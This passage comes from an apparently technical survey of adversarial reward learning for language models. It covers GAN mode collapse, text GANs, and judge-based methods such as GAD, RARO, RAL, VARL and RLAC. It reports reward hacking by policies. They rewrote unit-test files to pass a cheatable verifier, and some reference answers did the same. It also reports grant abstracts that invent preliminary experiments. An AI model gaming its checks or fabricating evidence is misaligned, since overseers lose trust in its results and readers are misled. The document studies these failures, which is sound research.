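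Their remedy, *minibatch discrimination*, gives the discriminator information about the rest of the batch. For each image, the discriminator adds up how similar certain learned features are to those of the other images. It still classifies images one by one, but an unusually high total is evidence that an image came from a collapsed generator.

*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler method, in which the discriminator sees two or more samples together, either all real or all generated, and gives one verdict on the whole pack. Only the discriminator's input layer has to grow. To see why this helps, suppose there are 100 good explanations of the tides, all equally common among the references, and the policy uses only five of them, equally often. A judge that hasn't learned which five will find nothing wrong with any single answer. But two of the policy's answers give the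 same explanation 20% of the time, compared with 1% for two references, and a judge that sees pairs can learn to spot that.

Metz and colleagues instead changed how the generator is trained. In an *unrolled GAN*, the algorithm simulates several future updates of the discriminator and calculates how each change to the generator would affect them. In the tides example, the policy's update would take into account that the score of "the moon and the sun" will fall as the policy uses it more. With ten simulated steps, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters in the ring. Training the discriminator for ten steps before each generator update doesn't have the same effect, because the generator's update is still calculated as if the discriminator were fixed.

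Lin and colleagues compared the methods on images made by stacking three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They ran one experiment with a standard design and two with small discriminators:

| Method | Combinations produced, standard design | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GAN | 79 | 79 | 488 |
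| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 264 | 837 |
| Unrolled GAN | 49 | 327 | 817 |
| PacGAN, packs of two | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
| PacGAN, packs of four | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

The figures for unrolled GANs come from earlier papers, so that comparison is less direct. Packing clearly helped in every setting. The evidence for the other two methods is weaker because their results varied so much with network design. In a separate test on simple two-dimensional data, Lin and colleagues gave ordinary discriminators more parameters and saw little improvement, which suggests that packing helps by changing the discriminator's input rather than its size.

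The judges in GAD, RARO and RAL never see several of the policy's answers together. Packing answers to the same prompt would require several references for that prompt, and most datasets have only one. A developer could instead pack answers to different prompts, each with its prompt attached. This might expose a policy that opens every essay the same way, but it would not reveal that the policy writes the same essay every time it gets the same prompt.

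### How much variety a limited judge can enforce

Even a well-trained discriminator may accept a narrow generator. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora et al., 2017) proves that a discriminator with $p$ parameters can't reliably distinguish the full data distribution from a fixed collection of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples from it, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the advantage the discriminator can gain. A network with $p$ parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, so a large enough random sample gives nearly the same average result as the full distribution for all of them. A generator that only repeats that sample can therefore fool the discriminator almost completely. Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

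The theorem shows that a narrow generator can pass the discriminator's test, but not that training will produce one. It is also a weak constraint on modern judges, because for a judge with 14 billion parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the collection would contain over a trillion answers.

A policy could give a trillion different answers to a trillion prompts and still have only one fixed answer to each. If each answer is as good and as typical as a reference, a judge that sees one answer per prompt could catch this policy only by memorizing its answers. Adversarial training on ordinary prompt-and-reference data therefore does little to stop a policy from answering a given question the same way every time. Such repetition hardly matters for a multiplication problem, but it is a problem when someone asks for ten story ideas.

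Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether GANs produce a narrow range of outputs in practice. Their test relies on the birthday paradox, in which two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday. In general, duplicates become likely once the sample size is around the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang generated batches of faces, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and checked those pairs by eye. For a standard GAN, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that the generator could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000-plus in the training set. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training image, so the generator had not simply memorized the data.

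The test can underestimate variety. If a generator produced one face 10% of the time and never repeated any other, even a batch of 20 would probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang reply that such uneven output is also a failure.

They also found that variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory had suggested. Results from Lin and colleagues don't support this very well. They applied the same test to batches of 1,024 faces from ordinary GANs with four sizes of discriminator. From the smallest to the largest, the share of batches with duplicates was 100%, 42%, 86% and 65%. Each figure comes from only 20 batches, and the pattern is too irregular to conclude that a larger discriminator reliably increases variety. With packs of two, the shares were 33%, 0%, 0% and 17%.

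### The record of text GANs

After *SeqGAN*, many researchers built GANs for text, and most at first reported only the quality of individual sentences. A generator that repeats one good sentence scores very well on such a measure. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this was by adjusting the *temperature* of ordinary language models. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next words, so lowering it produces safer and more repetitive text.

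One common test used artificial text from a known model, and used that model to compute exactly how improbable each generated sentence was. Lower scores were better. *SeqGAN* scored 8.74, and the best of the later GANs in the comparison scored 6.91. A model trained only to predict the next word scored 9.40 at normal temperature, 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4 and 4.58 near zero. The last of these was the best score of all, even though the model was producing a single sentence over and over.

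Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. Models with ordinary training beat the GANs across the whole range, on both artificial text and news. The researchers built their own GAN with improvements from several papers and gave it six times as many tuning runs as the ordinary model, so the GANs were not handicapped. The generator's output became much less varied when adversarial training began. The best GANs had long pretraining and very small learning rates, which suggests that they did well by changing little after pretraining.

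de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, asked whether a text GAN could work without any pretraining. Their discriminator scored every word instead of waiting for the end of the sentence, and they used very large batches and restricted the discriminator so that it would not memorize its data. They repeated the training from 50 random starting points, and none of the runs collapsed. On some measures, the result was about as good as ordinary training.

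Its *perplexity* was much worse, at 154 compared with 42 for a model trained the ordinary way. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between when it predicts real text. A model scores badly if it gives low probability to things that people write. The comparison favours ordinary training, which directly minimizes perplexity, but a gap this large probably reflects some lost variety. So text GANs could be stable, but there was still no good reason to prefer them to ordinary training.

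Co-training still gives the policy an incentive to collapse, but this record is weaker evidence against co-training today than it may seem. The early text GANs mostly used small networks, and they pretrained the generator on the same sentences that the discriminator later treated as real. This had already brought the generator close to its target, which may have left adversarial training little to add. In GAD and RAL, the policy and judge both start from large models trained on general text. The policy can already write fluently, so the judge has to look beyond broken grammar, and it starts with enough knowledge to do so. RAL also skips the pretraining on references, so its policy still has to learn its target during adversarial training. GAD is closer to the early text GANs because its policy first learns to copy GPT-5-Chat's answers, but adversarial training still improved on copying alone.

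### A collapse onto oysters

One of RAL's experiments provides a vivid example. Bou and colleagues collected 5,000 abstracts of medical and biomedical papers and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write abstracts like them. Every prompt was the same. It asked for a scientifically plausible research abstract and gave no title or field, so the policy could learn what to write about only from its rewards. Bou and colleagues compared training against a frozen judge with training against a co-trained one, for up to 2,000 steps:

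| | Frozen judge | Co-trained judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
| What the judge sees | a generated abstract and a real one | one abstract |
| Does its prompt name the field? | yes | no |
| Reward | 1 if it takes the generated abstract for the real one, otherwise 0 | its estimate of the probability that the abstract is real |
| Final topics | almost all about oysters | almost all biomedical |
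| Final diversity | far below the starting level | close to the starting level |

With the frozen judge, the reward rose steadily while diversity fell. At the end, 125 of 128 abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording differed, so a search for repeated phrases might have missed the collapse. Bou and colleagues printed two randomly chosen abstracts in full. In both, the oysters had spent 28 days in contaminated water and had an average shell length of 57.2 millimetres. Both abstracts had earned the full reward, possibly because they contained many doses, error margins and test statistics. The collapse happened despite a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the largest in any of RAL's experiments.

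With the co-trained judge, diversity fell at first and then recovered, while the share of biomedical abstracts rose to nearly 100%. One would expect this pattern if the policy had begun to concentrate on a few topics and the judge had then learned to recognize them. The recovery occurred without a replay buffer, which Bou and colleagues added only in their later experiment on grant abstracts.

They used another model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured diversity as the average distance between these lists. The untrained policy's diversity is a slightly odd standard for comparison, since that policy was free to write about any science. The diversity of the real abstracts would be a better standard. The measure might also miss a policy that used one template for a hundred different diseases.

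The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from updating the judge, because the two judges also differed in model, prompt and form of reward. The frozen judge had the advantage of information about the field and a real abstract to compare with each generated one, but its reward was all or nothing. Once oyster abstracts won every comparison, every answer in a group earned 1, so the reward no longer pushed the policy toward other answers. Comparing the co-trained Qwen judge with a frozen copy that used the same prompt and reward would isolate the effect of updating. The policy would probably narrow its output with any frozen judge, but a different one might at least have led it to a medical topic.

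### A policy too simple to match its references

A policy can also narrow because it can't produce the full range of references. Chi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of GAD. The teacher chooses among the digits 0 to 9, with probabilities that form several peaks. The student learns from samples of the teacher's choices but can represent only a single bell curve. It spread its probability across all the digits when it learned by copying, but concentrated on peaks it could reach when it trained with GAD.

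Copying and adversarial training penalize different mistakes. Suppose the teacher outputs 2 half the time and 7 the other half. Copying heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher outputs, so the student covers both numbers with a wide curve centred between them. It then often outputs 4 or 5, which the teacher never does. Adversarial training scores the student's own outputs, and the judge can easily tell that a 4 didn't come from the teacher. The student scores better by outputting 2 every time, even though it then never outputs 7.

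Chi and colleagues think this kind of narrowing makes GAD more effective at teaching small models. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives each user one answer, since one good style is better than a blend of two. The toy student has only one adjustable curve, though, so it is weak evidence of how much variety a model with billions of parameters would have to give up. Where a policy can't represent the alternatives, retraining the judge more often won't restore them.

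## Judges trained to tell reference answers from the policy's answers

GAD, RARO and RAL are the closest to GANs among current methods for training language models. In each, a judge learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers. The references are also the anchor, since neither the policy nor the judge can change them.

Earlier work tested the idea on a smaller scale. Wu, Li and Yu (2021), in *TextGAIL*, trained the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 against a judge that compared real and generated text. People preferred its output to that of a model with ordinary fine-tuning on two tasks with a prompt, but not on two without one. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the judge experts' written reasoning, and counted the policy's attempts as good examples when they reached the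 expert's final answer. GAD, RARO and RAL need only final answers, which are much easier to collect than written reasoning.

### How each judge learns and what it pays

In GAD, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt. The judge trains on pairs that each contain one of these answers and the same GPT-5-Chat answer, and the policy trains on the judge's raw scores.

RARO uses one model as both policy and judge, with a different prompt for each role. As the judge, the model writes out its reasoning before picking the reference answer from a pair. Reinforcement learning trains the model in both roles.

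RAL's judge can be of any size and is not given the policy's reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and the policy's entire reward is the probability the judge assigns to A. Answers in the wrong format get zero reward and are not passed to the judge, so that misplaced reasoning can't end up in its input.

| | GAD | RARO | RAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
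| Judge sees | one answer at a time | a reference and a policy answer | one answer at a time |
| Judge's training | Bradley–Terry loss on pairs | reinforcement learning on its verdicts | classification as reference or generated |
| Policy's reward | the judge's score | 1 if mistaken for the reference, 0.6 for a tie, otherwise 0 | probability of "reference" |
| Anchor | GPT-5-Chat's answers | GPT-5's puzzle solutions, known mathematical answers, published poems | correct answers to three kinds of problem, real abstracts |

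Cai and colleagues derive this kind of game from a more familiar goal, which is to make the reference answers as probable as possible. That is hard to do directly for a policy that reasons first, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. They look instead for a reward function $r$ whose best policy would give the references a high probability. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy has probabilities proportional to $q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the formula from the tides example. The average log-probability of the references then changes with the judge's parameters $\phi$ as

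$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{references}}[\nabla_\phi r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla_\phi r]\Big).$$

Following this gradient raises the judge's scores for references and lowers them for the policy's answers. Once the two groups have the same distribution, the averages cancel and the judge stops changing. The derivation assumes that the policy is always the best one for the current judge, which is only roughly true in training. It also doesn't cover RARO's side-by-side comparisons or its ties. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a game against a discriminator could teach reasoning from answers alone.

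### Imitating a stronger chatbot

The GAD experiments used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real conversations. The natural comparison is ordinary distillation, which trains the policy to copy those answers. For the evaluation, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and rated it alongside the policy's, so a score of 50 apparently means the two were about equally good. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on the main test set.

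| Policy | Before training | Copying | GAD | Extra tokens per answer, GAD over copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 120 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 120 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 75 |

GAD beat copying with all five policies, both on the main test set and on three others with prompts from other sources. On those three, copying helped little and sometimes hurt, whereas GAD always improved on the original model. People also compared answers from three of the policies on the main test set. In almost all match-ups, GAD won more than half of the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

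The gains over copying are small, and two features of the evaluation probably inflate them. GAD's developers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and picked the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. Picking the highest of several dozen noisy scores favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, and GPT-4o also produced the scores in the table. The developers chose checkpoints for the copying runs in the same way, so some of the inflation should cancel out.

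Length may also have raised GAD's scores. GPT-4o was instructed to consider "level of detail", and GAD's answers were longer than the copying policy's in every row.

The three Qwen policies had the largest gains over copying and also the largest increases in length. Five policies are too few to show how much of the gain comes from length, and people may like longer answers too. Comparing answers of equal length would help separate the effect of length from the rest of the gain.

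### Problems with a hidden verifier

RARO and RAL both include tasks that have a verifier, but they withhold it from the judge and the policy and use it only to measure progress. Readers can therefore compare the learned reward with the verifier's.

RARO's simplest task is Countdown, in which the policy has to combine four numbers to make 24. With 5, 33, 40 and 26, for example, (33 + 5) − (40 − 26) works. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 2.0% of these puzzles before training, 40.7% after copying the references, 54.4% after RARO and 57.7% after training with the verifier. The gap was wider on DeepMath's mathematics problems:

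| Policy size | Before training | Copying | RARO | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO achieved about 94% of the improvement from training with the verifier on Countdown, but only 55 to 60% on DeepMath, probably because DeepMath answers are harder to check. Checking a Countdown solution takes only arithmetic, even if finding one takes many attempts. When two answers to a DeepMath problem disagree, the judge often has to solve the problem to tell which is the reference. RARO also needed more training steps than training with the verifier did on Countdown, since the judge has to learn to tell the answers apart before its rewards are much use.

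Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks. A 0.6-billion-parameter policy multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy solved Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown in which the policy writes its expression into a Python file. An 8-billion-parameter policy converted SMILES strings, which describe a molecule's structure in a line of text, into chemical formulas. For ethanol, the string is CCO and the formula is C2H6O.

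| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier and judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the size of the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The figures for multiplication and formulas are accuracies. Those for Countdown-Code are average rewards, where a working solution earns 1 and a well-formed one that fails earns 0.2. In the row that combines the verifier and judge, their scores are multiplied, as in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), so a wrong answer earns little or nothing even if it closely resembles a reference answer.

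On the first two tasks, RAL with a larger judge did about as well as the verifier. Its leads of one and two points are within the sampling error of 800 test questions. RAL also trained for longer, because its judge had to learn the reward along the way. That gave it more time to learn and more checkpoints to choose from, since Bou and colleagues report each run's best result on the held-out questions. The results therefore suggest that RAL can match a verifier if it gets more training, which is quite impressive for a reward learned from examples.

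The lead on chemical formulas is too large to be sampling error. Bou and colleagues suggest that the verifier's all-or-nothing reward was the problem. If the policy is right 10% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 43% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from the prompt. A judge can still score C2H5O above C3H8O when the correct answer is ethanol, C2H6O, and more groups did produce a usable signal under RAL. A verifier could also give partial credit, for instance by counting the wrong atoms. The researchers calculated that number to track progress but didn't try it as a reward in this comparison.

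The combined row makes this explanation less certain. All correct answers to a prompt are the same formula, so the judge should give them nearly the same score, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the size of that score. Wrong answers earn zero with or without the judge. The policy should therefore have received almost the same advantages as with the verifier alone, yet it reached 0.776 instead of 0.679. The order in which the policy wrote the atoms may have mattered, or two runs with nearly identical rewards may simply end up ten points apart. The published error margins are about what 800 test questions alone would produce, so they don't seem to include variation between runs.

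Training a policy to copy the reference answers beat every other method on chemical formulas but failed almost completely on multiplication. The copying policies had to answer without reasoning first, while the others could reason. A small model can't multiply four-digit numbers without intermediate steps, so the multiplication results partly reflect the benefit of reasoning. Chemical formulas apparently require less reasoning, and a developer with good references for such a task would do better to train the policy to copy them.

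The references in these tasks are also unusually reliable. For multiplication and chemical formulas, each prompt has a single right answer, so a program that compares the policy's answer with the reference is a perfect verifier. Countdown-Code is a harder test, because many expressions can reach the target and the collection contains only one of them. But GPT-5.5 wrote those references, and the researchers kept only the ones that passed a program's checks, so every reference was correct even though the program gave the policy no rewards. Collections of essays or research proposals don't have that guarantee.

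### What a larger judge buys

In RAL, the judge's size mattered most where answers were hard to check. On multiplication, runs with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters both caught up with the verifier runs by 3,000 steps, and even the smallest judge got the policy to about 86%. On Countdown-Code, the policies with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse. The policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifier runs, and the one with a 32-billion-parameter judge passed them by 4,000 steps. The larger judges' scores tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely, so these judges were probably giving better rewards, not just learning faster.

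That judge was 19 times the size of its policy. A developer has to hold it in memory, run it on the policy's answers and keep training it, though nobody needs it after training. RAL reduces the computation by having the judge read only the final answer and output one token. Suppose the policy writes 2,000 tokens and the judge reads 300. If the computation per token is proportional to the model's size, scoring an answer with the 32-billion-parameter judge still takes nearly three times as much computation as writing it, not counting the computation needed to train the judge. RARO saves memory by using one model as both policy and judge, but its judge has to write out its reasoning for every comparison.

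The need for a larger judge is a bigger obstacle for a developer that wants to improve its largest model. Bou and colleagues could always use a larger judge from the same model family, up to the 235-billion-parameter model they used for grant abstracts. A developer working at the frontier may have no larger model to use.

### Poems and grant abstracts

Open-ended writing has no verifier to compare with, so the researchers had to rely on other models and people. For RARO, Cai and colleagues used about 40,000 published poems as references and had GPT-5 write a prompt to fit each one. When GPT-5 compared the 7-billion-parameter policy's poems with the published ones, it preferred the policy's poem 25.0% of the time after RARO, 5.9% after copying and 1.2% before training. GPT-5 took no part in the rewards, so the policy could not learn GPT-5's weaknesses directly. The comparison may slightly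 favor the policy, because the poets never saw the prompts GPT-5 used to judge their poems.

RAL's grant experiment also used human evaluators, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD in a biomedical field. Each evaluator saw a grant's title with one real and one generated abstract, and had to pick out the generated one. The *fooling rate* is the share of wrong choices, so random guessing would give about 50%.

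| Writer of the abstracts | Fooling rate, human experts | Fooling rate, five language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| The same model after RAL | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

After RAL, the experts could no longer tell the generated abstracts from real ones, but they hadn't been very good at it before. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the rise from 44% to 55% could be chance. The change in the language models' results is much clearer. These models probably detect small regularities that people miss, which would explain why they were so good at telling the abstracts apart at first.

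Fooling rates measure how closely proposals resemble funded abstracts, not how good the science is. The untrained Qwen model fooled more experts than three much stronger models did, but it probably didn't have the best research ideas. The judge's training data also included no rejected proposals, so it had no examples of what separates a fundable project from a weak one.

A more serious problem is that the training rewarded the policy for making up evidence. Real abstracts often describe preliminary results, and the judge can't tell whether any experiment took place. The policy received only a title, yet one of its abstracts reports that "our preliminary studies" had shown a new nanomedicine to work better in mice than a leading drug candidate for kidney injury. Another reports the discovery of a protein that young blood stem cells need. Both abstracts fooled all five language models and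 most of the experts. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge, which would at least let the judge detect when an abstract doesn't match them.

### From surface cues to deeper properties

Bou and colleagues argue that this kind of training acts as a curriculum. At first, the judge can recognize the policy's answers by their length, format or choice of words. As the policy learns to match the references in these respects, the judge has to find deeper differences. If this is right, a developer could start with a crude judge and end up with one that rewards good reasoning, without defining what good reasoning is.

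Some results suggest that the judges rewarded more than style. RAL's policies became much better at getting the right answer, and when the answer is a number, a change of style can't make it correct. In GAD, the policies that learned by copying GPT-5-Chat shared more short word sequences with it than the GAD policies did, but got lower ratings, so the judge was evidently rewarding more than familiar phrases. RAL's later grant abstracts contained hypotheses, experiments to test them and discussions of alternative explanations. The policy's reasoning also became more specific, though it was never shown to the judge.

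The arithmetic results are better evidence that a judge can learn to reward correctness than that it does so by first relying on surface cues, because a bare number has hardly any style to strip away. RAL's instructions also told the judge that the multiplication references were exact products, and they listed all the rules of a valid Countdown-Code solution. On its mathematical tasks, RARO asked the judge which answer was correct. These judges may have become better at checking, but they didn't have to work out from the references what to check. The chemistry and grant instructions contained no such rules, so those experiments are fairer tests of whether a judge can learn this from references.

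Memorization by the judge could also explain part of the success. RAL's multiplication run had 20,000 training problems and used 128 per step, so each problem came up about 19 times in 3,000 steps. The judge could have memorized the products without learning anything general about multiplication. The policy would still learn to multiply, because it never saw the memorized products. BigGAN's discriminator similarly memorized its training images and still trained a good generator. Memorization explains less on Countdown-Code, where the policy can find correct expressions that aren't among the reference answers. One could check for memorization by testing the trained multiplication judge on number pairs it had never seen.

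RARO partly tests what its judge learned. Cai and colleagues had a trained 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and its judge picked a winner in a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy by 10.6 points, from 57.8% to 68.4%. Both answers in every match came from the policy, so signs of the policy's authorship were little help, and the judge must have been responding to something related to correctness. But the untrained model gained 6.6 points from the same procedure, and the model trained with a verifier gained 10.7. Much of the judge's skill may therefore come from its original training and from learning to solve the problems, rather than from the contest with the policy. The judge's reasoning about poems can be hard to follow, as when it credits the winner with "a more static and inventive feeling" in one published example.

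Reference answers also don't determine which differences the judge should use. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. A judge might favour references because they are correct, because they are polished or because GPT-5.5 writes brackets in a certain way, and it probably uses several such features at once. On Countdown-Code, the judge could still tell the policy's solutions from the references late in training, perhaps because of harmless differences between correct solutions, and the policy kept improving. In GAD, the policies' answers remained longer than GPT-5-Chat's on every test set, although length is one of the most obvious surface cues. So the judge doesn't seem to exhaust the shallow differences before it turns to deeper ones.

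The grant abstracts are the most ambiguous case. A hypothesis that follows from earlier findings is a deep property of a proposal, but it often comes with a surface feature, such as a sentence beginning "our preliminary data". Judges saved at different stages of training could help to separate the two. A researcher could make two altered copies of a real abstract. The first would be reworded in the style of the untrained policy. The second would keep almost all of the original wording but propose an experiment that can't test the hypothesis. If the curriculum works as Bou and colleagues suggest, early judges should mark down only the first copy, and later judges should increasingly mark down the second.

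## Judges corrected by verifiers or by human preferences

A judge that learns only from reference answers can reward a convincing falsehood, as happened with the grant abstracts that reported experiments nobody had run. An outside check can catch some of these errors. Its results can override the judge's score or serve as labels for the judge's next update.

A developer who has such a check may still need a judge, because most checks are incomplete or expensive. Unit tests show whether code works, but they don't show whether a programmer could read it, and no team of experts can grade every proof that a policy writes during training.

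### Rewarding only answers that pass

*Right in the Right Way* introduces verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL). The policy's reward is the verifier's result, 0 or 1, multiplied by the discriminator's probability that the answer is a reference. The discriminator therefore affects the reward only when an answer passes the verifier. Of the policy's answers, it trains only on those that pass, because otherwise it could distinguish them from references by spotting wrong answers, which the verifier already does.

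The researchers tried VARL on about 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with unit tests and a human-written fix. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the verifier alone. The policy trained with only the verifier had learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The VARL policy made small changes, much like those in the human fixes. Small changes are easier for a programmer to review, so the discriminator provided a benefit that the unit tests could not reward.

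A third policy, trained on the discriminator's score alone, also made small changes but fixed no more bugs than before. This discriminator evidently learned what a human fix looks like but not how to tell whether a fix works. RAL's judges did learn to reward correct arithmetic, probably because it's much easier to check arithmetic by reading it than to tell whether a program works by reading it.

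Stories have no verifier, so the researchers used a frozen judge instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each of the policy's stories with a human-written one from Reddit for the same prompt, and the policy's story passed if it won. VARL raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as evaluated by a different judge, GPT-5.5. This was slightly less than with the frozen judge alone, but training with only the frozen judge made the policy's style narrow. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix because its discriminator penalized overused features.

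The discriminator in this experiment read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. The natural variation in length evidently wasn't enough to damp these swings, although it would damp them in the Dirac-GAN.

### A verifier that the policy can cheat

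The most striking VARL result comes from a version of Countdown-Code with a deliberate weakness. The policy returns both its solution and the test file, and the training verifier runs whatever test file it gets back, so a policy can pass by rewriting the tests. Policies trained with this verifier alone did so in more than 96% of their answers, at every KL penalty weight the researchers tried. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles the policy actually solved rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with a verifier it could not cheat.

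The KL penalty probably failed because it compares probabilities token by token. A tampered answer can reuse most of the text of an honest one, so it receives only a small penalty. The discriminator evaluates the whole answer and can easily detect an altered test file.

VARL's choice to multiply the two scores also matters. Suppose the discriminator gives honest answers 0.6 and tampered ones 0.02, and the policy can solve 20% of the puzzles. With multiplication, honest attempts earn 0.12 on average and tampering earns 0.02. With addition, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and tampering earns 1.02, so the policy does better by cheating. In the experiments, adding the scores worked about as well as multiplying them on bug fixing but considerably worse on Countdown-Code.

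The low rate of cheating is hard to explain, because 10% of the reference answers, which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote, also tampered with the tests. If the policy tampers 1% of the time, tampering is ten times as common among the references. The ideal discriminator would then score a tampered answer 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, so training would push the policy back towards tampering.

The actual discriminator didn't do this. The policy's tampering had risen briefly around step 30, and half of the generated answers used to train the discriminator were sampled from the whole run. The discriminator may therefore have kept treating tampering as a sign of the policy's work long after the policy had mostly stopped. If so, the policy became more honest than its references only because the discriminator lagged behind. Developers shouldn't count on such a lag, and *Right in the Right Way* doesn't claim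 that VARL will always prevent reward hacking.

### Letting the judge choose what to check

Other checks are accurate but slow. An eight-sentence biography can contain more than 30 factual claims, so verifying every claim in every training answer takes hundreds of thousands of checks. For code, the number of possible test cases is unlimited.

*RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the judge, called the critic, to decide what to check. The critic reads an answer and names one claim or test case on which the answer is likely to fail, and an external validator checks only that. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

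Let $R(y,c)$ be 1 if the answer $y$ passes the check $c$, and 0 if it fails. An answer is entirely correct if it passes even the check on which it does worst, so the two models play the game

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(y,c)].$$

This critic is an opponent in nearly the same sense as in Go, because it gains exactly when the policy loses and the validator decides which has won. The critic gets no reward for false accusations, so it can't win just by being harsh. At equilibrium, no critic can find a real fault in the policy's answers, so the policy isn't limited to matching the examples it could imitate. The policy might reach this equilibrium either by writing better answers or by saying less.

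For factual writing, the policies wrote biographies of people on Wikipedia, with 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The researchers trained both models with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of outputs that succeeded relative to outputs that failed. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter policy writing eight sentences:

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Checks used |
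| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Frozen judge | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

RLAC was about as accurate as checking every claim and used less than a fifth of the checks. But the same tool, FactScore, both validated claims in training and produced these results, so any exploitation of its errors would not show up in them.

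The comparison with a frozen critic is less clear than the paper suggests. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct claims, 82.5% compared with 81.7%. But the policy trained with it also made fewer claims per biography, with 17.8 correct and 3.8 wrong, compared with 21.6 correct and 4.8 wrong for the policy trained with the co-trained critic. Of the roughly five extra claims, 78% were correct. Whether that's an improvement depends on how much errors matter to the reader.

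There is better evidence that updating kept the critic useful. By the end of training, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic flagged as wrong were correct, compared with about 60% for the co-trained critic. The frozen critic had mostly stopped finding errors, even though the biographies still contained some.

The results on code also favour RLAC, but by small margins. RLAC raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score over several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, while training that ran all the available tests raised it to 52.3. For a version of the model already tuned to follow instructions, the average was 55.1 before training, 56.6 with RLAC and 55.9 with all the tests. Over three rounds, a frozen critic's success rate at exposing real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the co-trained critic's stayed above 39%. But on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems,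 the policy trained with the co-trained critic scored only 1.2 points higher than the one trained with the frozen critic, a difference of two problems.

*RLAC* reports that its code training ran 97.5% fewer tests than the usual method. Much of that reduction comes from using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, RLAC ran about 96 tests and the usual method about 357, so choosing the tests well cut the number by roughly three quarters. Neither reduction accounts for the computation needed to run and train the critic.

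The method depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced its results with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. This dependence also limits where the method can help with essays. If a critic pointed out a false date or a misquoted source, a validator could look it up, but no lookup could settle whether an argument is shallow.

### Judging the reasoning behind an answer

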